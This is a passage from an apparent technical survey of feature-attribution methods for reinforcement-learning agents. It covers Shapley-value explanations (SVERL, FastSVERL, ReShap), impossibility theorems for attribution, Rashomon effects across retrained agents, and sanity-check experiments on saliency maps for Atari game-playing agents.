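This wouldn't work for an outcome. Averaging over similar-looking states gives the usual return from those states, not what the agent would earn from this particular state if it couldn't see part of it. To find that out, one has to keep the state fixed, let the agent act on what it can see, and follow the consequences:

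ṽₛ(C) = E_μ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

Here μ is a modified policy that uses π̃ₛᵃ(C) every time the agent visits state s and the original policy π everywhere else. Any change in the return must therefore come from how the agent acts in s. If the agent lost the features in every state, a drop in the return could come from a mistake hundreds of steps later, in a state with quite different features. *BXRL* (2026) also describes a global version that restricts the features in all states, which measures how much the agent relies on a feature in general.

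In the road-sign example, the car loses 1 point for each turn and gains 10 for reaching the destination. A wrong turn at the second sign takes the car off the map and ends the episode.

| Sign | Target | Both features | One feature (either) | Neither | Score per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | Probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Right, 10 miles | Return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
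| Right, 10 miles | Predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | Return | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Left, 2 miles | Predicted return | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

At the first sign, both routes lead to the destination, so the return is 8 whatever the car sees. At the second sign, a random turn earns 9 points or loses 1, averaging 4, so the two features together are worth 5 points. The prediction scores compare each sign with the average value of 8.5.

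The contrast is sharper in Beechey and colleagues' tic-tac-toe example, where an optimal agent plays an optimal opponent, so every game ends in a draw and the expected return is always zero. In one position the agent must block a line or lose. The outcome scores are highest for the opponent's two squares, because an agent that couldn't see them might fail to block. The prediction scores are all zero, because the return is the same whatever is on the board. A researcher who used Shapley values for this agent's value estimates to explain its play would wrongly conclude that the board doesn't affect its moves.

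*BXRL* points out that outcome scores measure only how useful a feature is for making decisions. If a car has too little fuel to reach its destination by any route, the fuel gauge gets an outcome score of zero, even though the fuel level is the reason the journey fails. The prediction scores would reflect the gauge's importance.

A negative outcome score is also easy to misread. In a small gridworld, the best move is east from one cell and north from all the others. In one of the north cells, an agent that knows neither coordinate has an expected return of 6.83. If it learns only the y-coordinate, it is more likely to mistake its position for the east cell, and its expected return falls to 6.5. If it knows the x-coordinate, or both coordinates, the return is 7. The y-coordinate's score is therefore about −0.17, even though an agent that already knows the x-coordinate loses nothing by learning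 the y-coordinate.

Averaging the scores for actions or predictions over many states doesn't give a general ranking of the features. Beechey and colleagues prove that these averages are exactly zero for every feature if each state is weighted by how often the agent visits it, because the scores measure departures from an average and the departures cancel out. The averages of outcome scores need not be zero, but Beechey and colleagues say it is unclear whether they are useful.

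They also warn that Shapley values do not reveal causes or the agent's internal reasoning, and their own mistakes in their 2023 paper support this. When interpreting scores from a taxi game, they accidentally swapped terms for the x- and y-coordinates, and they reached a partly wrong explanation because they looked at only some of the subsets.

### The cost of exact values

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires v(C) for all 2ⁿ subsets of the n features. That is 4 subsets for the road sign and 65,536 for 16 features. For the 28,224 inputs of the standard Atari network, the number of subsets has about 8,500 digits.

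Each value of v(C) is also an average over states. Beechey and colleagues applied SVERL to Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 grid, which has 16 features and about 175,000 states, so a single explanation can involve around 11.5 billion terms. They describe this as the limit of what is feasible. Even there, they used simulated games to estimate the returns for the outcome scores.

A faster algorithm probably can't avoid the problem in general. *Verified SHAP* (2026) notes that computing exact Shapley values for neural networks is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. To see why, suppose a network reads n binary inputs and outputs 1 if they satisfy a formula and 0 otherwise. If missing inputs are equally likely to take either value, then by the efficiency axiom the scores add up to the network's output minus its average output over all 2ⁿ inputs. Anyone who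 had the scores could therefore count the formula's solutions by subtracting the sum of the scores from the network's output and multiplying the result by 2ⁿ.

*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) proves that the problem is this hard even for a network with one hidden layer and binary activations. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) extends the hardness results to several types of network and to other ways of filling in missing features, so switching from the conditional to the marginal version doesn't remove the difficulty.

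These results concern the worst case, and Shapley values are easy to compute for some controllers. For the linear cart-pole controller, the marginal version gives each input a Shapley value of −kᵢ(xᵢ − x̄ᵢ), where x̄ᵢ is the input's average. Computing this takes one subtraction and one multiplication per input because the inputs do not interact.

### Training networks to estimate the scores

The usual way to approximate Shapley values is to sample random orders of the features instead of trying them all. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, decided against this because the sampling would have to start again for every state and after every policy change. Their method, FastSVERL, trains neural networks to output the Shapley values.

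One network learns the characteristic function. To explain an action, the network takes a state in which a special value replaces the missing features, and learns to predict the probability that the agent assigns to the action given the full state. Many states look the same once some features are missing, so the network can't predict the correct probability for all of them. The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average probability across those states, which is the characteristic value.

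A further network outputs a Shapley value for each feature. Its training follows a method that Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021), in *FastSHAP*, developed for explaining ordinary predictive models. The algorithm repeatedly draws a state s and a subset C, and adjusts the weights to reduce

[v(C) − v(∅) − Σ_{i∈C} φ̂ᵢ(s)]²

so that the scores of the features in C add up to what those features achieve together. It draws each very small or nearly complete subset more often than each medium-sized one, which makes the exact Shapley values the best solution. Afterwards, FastSVERL divides any remaining gap equally among the features, so that the total is correct.

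Outcome scores need another intermediate network. Estimating the return separately for every state and feature subset would require solving 2ⁿ × |S| learning problems, where |S| is the number of states. FastSVERL avoids this by training one value network, much like a DQN, that takes the state to be explained and the known features as extra inputs. An outcome explanation therefore depends on three trained networks in addition to the agent.

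Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on small problems where they could calculate exact values. In a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, the mean squared error of all three networks fell below 0.01. This still allows a typical error of up to 0.1, which is large compared with the action scores of 0.25 in the road-sign example. Errors also accumulated when networks learned from the output of another trained network, making them less accurate than networks that learned from exact values. In a larger version with 15 features and over 100,000 states, the errors were again low for actions and predictions, but calculating exact outcome scores was already infeasible.

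They then trained FastSVERL on versions that are far too large for exact calculation.

| Features | States (at least) | Training updates, action scores | Final loss, action scores | Final loss, outcome scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 43 million | 731,000 | 0.0013 | 0.158 |
| 30 | 3.5 billion | 784,000 | 0.0010 | 0.633 |
| 36 | 280 billion | 712,000 | 0.0019 | 0.757 |

The update counts cover only the network that outputs the scores. Learning the characteristic function for actions took another 1.1 to 1.3 million updates. The number of updates hardly changed as the number of states grew more than 6,000-fold, but in another test environment it grew roughly polynomially with the number of states.

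The loss for the outcome scores rose almost fivefold. Part of the increase is due to scale, because the range of possible returns widens from 7 points to 11, which could account for a factor of about 2.5. The rest may mean that the outcome scores get worse as the game grows, but the losses alone can't establish that. Beechey and Şimşek point out that a low loss shows only that the scores fit the characteristic network's approximations, which may be wrong.

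They also tried dropping the characteristic network for actions. For each subset of known features, the algorithm instead picks a random recorded state that matches them and uses the agent's action probability in that state. This roughly halved the training time and removed one source of error, but doing the same for outcome scores saved little computation.

### When the explanation is itself a network's output

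FastSVERL makes scores practical to compute by adding networks that are about as opaque as the agent. A strange score could come from the agent or from any of the added networks, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

The axioms are less reassuring here than for exact values. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the scores for actions and predictions are exact if the networks are flexible enough and training finds the best possible weights. They have no such proof for the value network behind the outcome scores, because nobody has a general convergence guarantee for this kind of training. The efficiency axiom can't serve as a check either, because the final correction makes the scores add up to the required total even if the network's weights are random.

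The explanation networks learn from the states the agent visits, so they have probably seen few examples of rare situations. An engineer investigating a crash would want explanations for these situations in particular.

The explanations can also lag behind the agent. Beechey and Şimşek trained an agent and its explanation networks together, and the error in the explanations spiked when the agent improved quickly, unless the explanation networks got about ten updates per agent update.

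Still, a learned explanation can be tested because its target is precisely defined. *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification* (2023) did this for text classifiers, using slow sampling to produce reference scores. Its learned explainer was more accurate than FastSHAP and a sampling method with a budget of 200, but less accurate than that method with a budget of 2,000 or 8,000. Similar checks on a few states of a large game would be better evidence of FastSVERL's accuracy than its training loss is. However, there are proofs that even exact scores can mislead.

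### Compressing the screen to 16 features

FastSVERL's largest test had 36 features, far fewer than an Atari screen has. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tried to close this gap by shrinking the input. Their agents use a convolutional encoder that turns the usual four frames into 16 numerical features. They ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, recorded the features and the chosen action at every step, and calculated Shapley values for the features. They then trained a simple *surrogate* (a decision tree, logistic regression or linear regression) to imitate the agent's choices from the same 16 features.

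ReShap trains its surrogates on all the recorded states and does not use the Shapley values to build them, so the surrogates' success is not evidence that the values are right. In an earlier version of the method, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) used Shapley values to group the states of Ms. Pac-Man into nine clusters, one per action, and trained the surrogate on only 36 points, one for each pair of clusters.

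The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's return. PPO and A2C are algorithms that train a policy directly.

| Game | Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
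| Lunar Lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar Lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar Lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1471.0 |

The decision trees did very well on the two Atari games, but those returns come from the full trees, while the trees that Qian and colleagues print are cut to three levels. The Ms. Pac-Man task may also have been easy, since the PPO agent's recorded choices seem to cover only four of the nine available actions.

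Qian and colleagues also measured fidelity, the share of states in which the surrogate and the agent choose the same action. For the DQN agent in Lunar Lander, the tree had a fidelity of 78 percent but earned less than half of the agent's return. Logistic regression had a lower fidelity, 73 percent, but earned almost twice the agent's return. Neither surrogate explains the agent's results well. A few disagreements at critical moments can decide a landing, and a surrogate that lands better than the agent must be behaving differently.

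The linear surrogate failed because it treats action numbers as quantities. In Lunar Lander, action 1 fires the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so a surrogate whose output falls midway between left and right fires the main engine. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that this is ill-posed, but their characteristic function for policies that output a single action has the same flaw, because it averages action numbers over states. Beechey and colleagues had already criticised earlier work for this and used the probability of each action instead.

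The A2C agent for Ms. Pac-Man chose action 8 in all 173,506 recorded states, and the one for Road Runner chose action 4 in all 278,159. Their Shapley values were close to zero for every feature, which is correct because no feature can change an action that is always the same. A method that highlighted the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man would have failed this test. But input scores don't capture how these agents' returns depend on the action they keep choosing, and the credit or blame for that action belongs to the weights and the training that fixed it.

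### Where the difficulty went

Compression solves the counting problem, because 16 features have only 65,536 subsets. But each feature is a complicated function of all 28,224 inputs. One path through the Ms. Pac-Man tree picks action 7 if feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is at most 1.97 and feature 11 is at most 20.08. The rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't show whether the agent is fleeing from a ghost or heading for a pellet. Qian and colleagues list this lack of meaning as a limitation.

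Lunar Lander needs no encoder because its eight inputs are already physical quantities such as height, speed and angle. Vertical speed had the largest Shapley values for all three agents, which makes sense for a landing craft, and an engineer could test its influence by changing the speed in the simulator. The same engineer could not change feature 13 on an Atari screen in a comparable way without knowing which pixels affect it.

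Judging by parameter counts, the surrogate explains little of the network. If the encoder keeps the standard convolutional layers but ends in 16 units instead of 512, it has 128,176 parameters, while a final layer that turns the 16 features into scores for nine actions has 153. The surrogate then replaces about 0.1 percent of the network, and the other 99.9 percent still processes every frame before the surrogate receives any input.

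A feature's index, like any unit's, is specific to its network, so a high score for feature 13 in one agent can't be compared with the score for feature 13 in another. Relating these scores to the game would require a saliency map for each of the 16 features, and any error in the maps would carry over into the explanation.

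## What has been proved about the limits of feature attribution

Suppose two self-driving agents each receive two warning signals, one from a camera and one from a radar. The first agent brakes only if both signals are on, and the second brakes if at least one is on. Both signals are currently on, so both agents brake. The table counts braking as 1 and not braking as 0, and treats a missing signal as off.

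| Agent | Neither signal | One signal | Both signals | Shapley value of each signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes only if both are on | 0 | 0 | 1 | ½(0 + 1) = 0.5 |
| Brakes if either is on | 0 | 1 | 1 | ½(1 + 0) = 0.5 |

Both calculations are correct and satisfy all four Shapley axioms. But if the radar fails, the first agent stops braking and the second brakes as before. Nobody could infer this difference from the scores.

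Filling in missing signals differently would give these two agents different scores. If each signal is independently on half the time and a missing signal takes a random value, the first agent scores 0.375 and the second scores 0.125. For neural networks, though, this doesn't solve the problem in general, because other pairs of networks that behave differently will then share a score.

### One score for opposite behaviours

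Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for a large family of methods, a user who sees only the attribution scores has no guarantee of doing better than a random guess about how the network would respond if one input changed.

The theorem covers methods with two properties. Let f be the network's output, x the input to explain, and μ a *baseline*, which is a distribution of inputs for comparison (it can also be a single input, such as a black image). A method is *complete* if its scores φⱼ satisfy the efficiency axiom, measured from the average output over the baseline:

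Σⱼ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from μ

A method is *linear* if, whenever the network is a sum of separate functions of each feature, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + fₚ(xₚ), it gives feature j the same score as it would if the network were fⱼ alone.

SHAP, the usual name for Shapley values of a model's inputs, has both properties in its marginal version. So does *integrated gradients* for suitably smooth networks. This method moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′ to x, averages the derivative along the way, and multiplies it by the distance covered:

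φⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × (average of ∂f/∂xⱼ along the line)

The theorem doesn't apply to plain gradients, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they lack the two properties. It also doesn't apply to layer-wise relevance propagation, whose scores add up to the output itself instead of a difference from a baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional Shapley values that Beechey and colleagues prefer, but they did not prove one. When the features are independent, the conditional and marginal versions are the same, so the theorem covers that case.

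The user's question is how f behaves when feature j moves by at most δ and the other features stay fixed. Take two candidate answers, g₀ and g₁. For example, the output might rise with the feature under g₀ and fall under g₁. A test takes the scores and picks one of the two answers, possibly with some randomness. Its *specificity* is the probability that it correctly picks g₀, for the least favourable model that behaves like g₀. Its *sensitivity* is the corresponding probability for g₁. The theorem states that every test based on complete and linear scores satisfies

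specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

The class of possible models must be mildly rich, meaning that it includes functions that follow g₀ or g₁ near x and are piecewise linear further away. Large enough ReLU networks can represent such functions. Linear models don't meet this condition, because if a linear cart-pole controller's force rises with the pole's angle near the upright position, it rises at every other angle too. The baseline must also put some probability on inputs outside the δ-neighborhood of x, as a black image or a set of ordinary training examples normally does.

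The proof needs only functions of a single feature. For these, completeness requires the score to equal f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline. Suppose the feature is a car's speed, the output is its braking force, the current speed is 1 and the baseline speed is 0. The table describes three networks whose output is linear between the listed speeds.

| Network | Force at speed 0 | At 0.8 | At 1 | At 1.2 | Score | Effect of a small increase in speed |
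|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | 1 | More braking |
| B | 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | Less braking |
| C | 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 | −1 | More braking |

A and B have the same score but respond in opposite ways, while A and C respond identically near the current speed but have opposite scores. The general proof fixes the behaviour near x, then adjusts the slope of a linear piece farther away until the baseline average produces the desired score. This gives one model that behaves like g₀ near x and another that behaves like g₁, both with a score of zero. A test that picks g₁ with probability h when the score is zero must do so for both models. Its specificity is therefore at most 1 − h and its sensitivity at most h, so they add up to at most 1.

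The problem in the two-signal braking example came from the interaction between the signals. The theorem's construction has no interactions and needs only a bend in the response to a single input. Switching from SHAP to integrated gradients doesn't help, since the two methods agree on all functions without interactions. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues more generally that methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions.

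The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't imply that every score is misleading. A plain gradient would distinguish A from B, because it measures the slope at the current speed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients reliably detect whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature. This guarantee doesn't extend to larger changes.

### Fixing the question and querying the network

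Bilodeau and colleagues advise users to define exactly what they want to know and then find out by running the model on relevant inputs. Two extra runs are enough to tell the two braking agents apart, one with only the camera signal switched off and one with only the radar switched off. The first agent brakes in neither run, while the second brakes in both.

Whether an attribution score is wrong also depends on the question it is meant to answer. *Explainable AI needs formalization* criticises SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and other methods for giving importance to *suppressor variables*, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor measures distance plus glare, and a second measures only glare. An agent can subtract the second reading from the first to recover the distance. The glare reading alone is unrelated to distance, so a high score for it would mislead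 someone looking for predictors of distance. But changing the glare reading would change what the agent does, so the high score is right for someone asking what the agent depends on.

Querying a model directly can detect sensitivity to chosen features with a guaranteed success rate. Bilodeau and colleagues consider ten pixels where a watermark might appear and test whether changing them by up to 5 percent can change the output by more than 1 percent. If the output never changes faster than the input, about 20,000 random queries are enough to detect such a sensitivity more than 90 percent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. At that rate, 20 pixels would take around 200 million queries, so the method can't search a whole Atari screen for combinations that matter. It works best when someone already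 suspects that a particular object affects the output.

For an agent, the amount of computation also depends on what is being explained. A query about an action takes one run of the network, while a query about an outcome requires continuing the episode from the altered observation, perhaps many times.

### Correlated inputs and retrained models

The theorem about complete and linear scores concerns a single trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, ask what happens to a ranking of features when somebody trains the model again. They define three properties:

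- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's attribution for the first is larger.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- It is *complete* if it ranks every pair of features, with no ties. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to a total.

They prove that no ranking has all three properties if equally good models can differ in which of two correlated features matters more. This condition is called the *Rashomon property*.

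Suppose a ranking is complete, stable and faithful, and that one model gives the camera signal a larger attribution than the radar signal while another does the reverse. Because the ranking is complete, it has to put one signal first, say the camera. Because it is stable, it then puts the camera first for both models. But to be faithful to the second model, it has to put the radar first, which is a contradiction. Caraker and colleagues also checked the proof in Lean, a computer proof checker.

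The proof is short because most of what it needs is already assumed in the Rashomon property. It is harder to establish when that property holds. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is inevitable when the data and the training procedure treat two correlated features alike, since chance then decides which one a model favours. Two retrained models would disagree about which feature to favour half the time.

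Their experiments fit this account. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size have a correlation of 0.98, and their order of importance flipped in 48 percent of comparisons between retrained models. In a set of loan records, a borrower's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but their order was stable because age contributed about three times as much. Features therefore have to be similarly important as well as correlated for their order to be unstable, although the paper's subtitle suggests that correlation is enough.

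Those results are for models built from decision trees. Neural networks were less stable. Across 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data, 380 of the 435 pairs of features had flip rates above 10 percent. When Caraker and colleagues kept one network fixed and repeated only the sampling behind the SHAP values, the number fell to 47, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

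Their remedy is to train M models and average the size of each feature's SHAP values across them. Features that are interchangeable on average end up roughly tied, so the method gives up completeness in exchange for stability. If Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is how much that gap varies between models, keeping the flip rate at 5 percent takes about

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ²

models. For the two tumour measurements this comes to about 120. In the experiment, the flip rate fell from 45 percent with one model to 30 percent with 25, and to zero with 50. The zero is weak evidence, because the experiment had only 50 models in total, so averages of 50 may all have used the same ones.

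Training 25 or 120 copies of a large agent would be very expensive. The averaged attribution also describes the training procedure rather than one model. If the deployed agent ignores the radar, an attribution that ties camera and radar is wrong for that agent, however stable it is. An engineer investigating a crash needs to know about the agent that crashed and does not need the explanation to be stable.

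Faithfulness in this theorem also means something weaker than fidelity. It requires agreement with the model's attribution scores, and those may themselves misrepresent what the output depends on. (The paper also describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity can't coexist. That is a mistake, since SHAP has both properties.)

### Whether the conditions hold for agents

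Neither theorem is about agents that act over many steps, so applying them to reinforcement learning takes some inference.

For a single decision, the standard Atari agent is an ordinary ReLU network, so the theorem for complete and linear scores probably applies to attributions of a Q-value. Pixels take discrete grey levels, but Bilodeau and colleagues note that the same argument works for inputs with more than a few distinct values.

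Training selects networks that play well, but with stacked frames this doesn't rule out the problematic networks in the proof. A brick that hasn't moved has the same brightness in all four frames. An input in which the brick is missing from one frame but present in the next three almost never occurs, so a network can respond to it in any way without losing points. The marginal version of SHAP creates many such inputs.

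Integrated gradients with a black baseline has a similar problem. If a hypothetical network's Q-value is 5 for the real observation and −20 for a black screen, the scores must add up to 25, even if the network was never trained to output −20. Huber and colleagues found strongly negative Q-values for overwritten frames.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to outcomes, because the return also depends on the environment and can jump when the agent switches to a different action. But the two-signal example still works for outcomes. If braking earns a return of 1, failing to brake earns 0, and a missing signal again counts as off, each signal's outcome score is 0.5 for both agents.

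Nobody seems to have proved the Rashomon property for stacked frames, but it is plausible because the four copies of a motionless brick are perfectly correlated and the network's weights are randomly initialized in the same way for all four frames. However, the same filters also process the ball, and the newest frame contains information about the ball that the older ones lack. The frames are therefore not fully interchangeable, and the inevitability argument of Caraker and colleagues doesn't strictly apply. Retraining an agent might add further variation, because each new agent learns from the experience its own actions produce.

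Experiments give more direct evidence that retrained agents rely on different inputs. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a simplified maze game and tested whether they recognised the goal by its colour or its shape. Changing only the random seed could change an agent's preference. The agents learned to detect the goal through one colour channel, chosen arbitrarily. These findings come from observing the agents' behaviour over more than 10 million episodes, so they don't depend on any attribution method being right.

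In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal taxi driver, whose state has ten features such as position and fuel. They used a program to build every state each policy could reach, and found that 82 of the networks behaved identically on a task of five jobs. Gradient-based rankings of the features still differed among these 82 networks. Fuel came second in some rankings and third in others, and the passenger's coordinates changed places further down.

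The differences inside the networks affected their behavior when Gross and colleagues extended the task to seven jobs. Five networks that had behaved identically then had success probabilities of 0, 1, 0, 0.18 and 0.94. Gross and colleagues did not test whether the feature rankings could have predicted which networks would fail. Every ranking they print puts the same feature first, a flag for whether the episode is over. The flag presumably never changes while the taxi still has decisions to make, so the top-ranked feature may have no influence on those decisions.

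This study supports the Rashomon property for sequential tasks, but in a mild form. Its networks learned by imitation instead of from rewards, and they had ten inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Attributions can differ considerably between networks when inputs are longer, at least in classifiers. *Signal or noise?* compared electrocardiogram classifiers that differed only in their random seed. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52.

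### Usefulness in the average case

A defender of attribution can reply that worst-case theorems are weak evidence about practice because, unlike trained networks, the networks in the proofs are built to produce misleading scores. Scores that fail for some possible network might still be right most of the time.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested this reply in two ways. First, they considered the functions axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, and asked whether a complete and linear score at x = 1 has the same sign as the slope there. They proved that the signs disagree for at least a quarter of these functions when the baseline average of Xⁿ lies between ½ and 1. However, their proof also assumes that the baseline average of X is zero, which the stated result omits. Without this condition, the error rate can be much lower. For example, the signs disagree about 4 percent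 of the time when n = 2, the average of X is 0.7 and the average of X² is 0.51. Errors can therefore be common even for simple functions, but their frequency depends heavily on the baseline.

The second test is more persuasive because it used networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and set two tasks. The first was to say whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and the second was to find the features the output was most sensitive to. They found the right answers by varying each feature by up to 10 percent of its range and running the network.

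SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better than guessing on the five tabular datasets, which had roughly ten features each, but no method did so on the three image datasets. The defender's reply therefore fails for SHAP and integrated gradients on these tasks, but it holds for some simpler methods on some tabular data.

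Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be close to linear, which would make gradients informative. If that explanation is right, attributions are more likely to work for an agent with a few physical inputs, such as the eight in Lunar Lander, than for one that plays from the screen. The image experiments scored single pixels, but people who look at a saliency map usually want to know about regions, such as the ball or the paddle. A method could do badly on single pixels and still rank those regions correctly.

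## Experiments that test saliency maps on game-playing agents

Experiments have to test indirectly whether a saliency map ranks the ball, the paddle and the bricks in the right order, because nobody can look up the correct ranking inside a trained network. Researchers have done this by randomising the network's weights, uncovering the screen in the order of the map's scores, editing the game, and trying to predict an agent's actions from its maps.

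### Randomising the weights

In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed two checks for saliency maps of image classifiers, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. The model-randomisation check, a version of the training test, replaces the trained weights with random numbers to see whether the map changes. Guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two relatives of the gradient method, failed this check. The data-randomisation check trains a new network on shuffled labels. An agent has no labels to shuffle, and the nearest equivalent, shuffling its rewards, would require a new training run.

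Huber and colleagues applied the model-randomisation check to five perturbation methods: occlusion with black squares, the blur method of Greydanus and colleagues, SARFA, RISE and LIME. They trained DQN agents on two games that DQN plays very well (Breakout and Space Invaders) and two that it plays badly (Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite). They randomised each network's layers one after another, starting with the output layer, until the whole network was random. After each step, they compared the new maps for 1,000 states per game with the originals, using the rank correlation between pixels, a measure of structural similarity, and the correlation between the maps' edges.

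Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best methods for image classifiers do. The exception was the blur method, whose maps changed little when the output layer's weights were randomized. This is a serious fault, because the output layer determines which action the agent chooses.

Huber and colleagues changed one part of the method at a time and found that the cause was the scoring formula, not the blur. Replacing the blurred circles with black ones made almost no difference. But scoring each blur by the drop in the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the squared change in all the outputs, made the maps far more dependent on the output layer.

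Some algebra suggests why. Let Δh be the change that a blur causes in the last hidden layer, and let W be the output layer's weights. The original score is ½‖WΔh‖². If W is random, with m outputs and independent weights of mean zero and variance σ², the expected score is

½mσ²‖Δh‖²

With a random output layer, the map mostly shows how much each blur changes the hidden layer's activations. The trained output layer can produce a similar map, since a large change tends to move some of the Q-values. The corrected score uses only the output weights for the chosen action, so it depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. Randomizing those weights changes their direction, which changes the map.

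LIME also raised a concern, because the edges in its maps stayed almost the same however many layers were random. Huber and colleagues think this is harmless, because LIME divides the frame into superpixels before it runs the network, so the superpixel borders are the same for every network. The other two measures of similarity did fall.

A randomisation check can rule a method out, but passing it is weak evidence in a method's favour. For example, a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator and then drew noise would produce worthless maps, yet it would pass easily because any change to the weights would give a completely different map.

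### Uncovering the screen in order of importance

The *insertion metric*, which Vitali Petsiuk and colleagues introduced for classifiers, tests whether the highest-scoring pixels influence the output. It starts with a completely covered frame and uncovers the pixels from highest score to lowest. If the map is right, the network's output should recover quickly.

Huber and colleagues uncovered 84 of the 7,056 pixel positions at a time and ran the network after each of the 84 steps. They recorded the output for the action the agent had chosen in the original frame and measured the area under the resulting curve. The area is about 0.9 if the output jumps from 0 to 1 after 8 steps, and 0.5 if it jumps after 42. They left out the reverse test, which covers the most important pixels first, because they considered it too similar to how perturbation methods make their maps.

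Huber and colleagues tried covering the pixels with black and with random noise. As the output, they recorded either the Q-value, divided by its value for the original frame, or the advantage. They also scored maps that ranked the pixels in random order for comparison. The table gives some of the average scores, with the best of three versions of LIME in each row.

| Game, output and covering | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
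|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, black | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value, noise | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, black | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage, noise | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Frostbite, advantage, noise | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
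| Space Invaders, advantage, noise | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

In the last two rows, the random maps beat every method. Their lead over the best methods is too small to mean much, since the scores had standard deviations of around 1 in Frostbite and 3 to 4 in Space Invaders. A useful method should still have clearly beaten a random order, and none did, even though Huber and colleagues had tuned each method's settings to do well on this same metric.

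The rankings also reverse when the test uses noise instead of black. For the advantage in Ms. Pac-Man, SARFA goes from first to last, well below the random map. Occlusion does the same for the Q-value. Both methods had used black patches to make their maps. When Huber and colleagues used grey patches for occlusion instead, its score in the noise test rose from 0.54 to 2.98 for the Q-value. When they used a blur for SARFA, its score in that test rose from −0.74 to 1.12 for the advantage. With these settings, however, both methods fell to about the level of random maps when the test used black.

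An occlusion map made with black patches measures how the network responds to black patches, and an insertion test with black covering measures nearly the same thing. High agreement between them is evidence that the map describes the network's response to black patches, but much weaker evidence that it shows what the agent relies on during a normal game, when the screen isn't covered.

A map can also score highly without being good. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, as the size of the scores suggests, a map that restored the original Q-value at once should score about 1. Occlusion scored 3.08 in Ms. Pac-Man and one version of LIME scored 7.48 in Breakout, so the partly covered frames must have received much higher Q-values than the real ones in at least some states. This overshoot raises the score, even though it takes the network's estimate further from its estimate for the real frame.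 States with a very small original Q-value could also inflate the average, because the metric divides by that value.

In practice, state values and advantages need different saliency maps. With black covering, SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where a version of LIME beat it. This fits SARFA's design, which targets the choice of action. For the Q-value, occlusion was best in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, and LIME was best in the other two games. RISE was the least sensitive to the type of covering, but it did considerably worse than occlusion or SARFA did when their settings suited the test.

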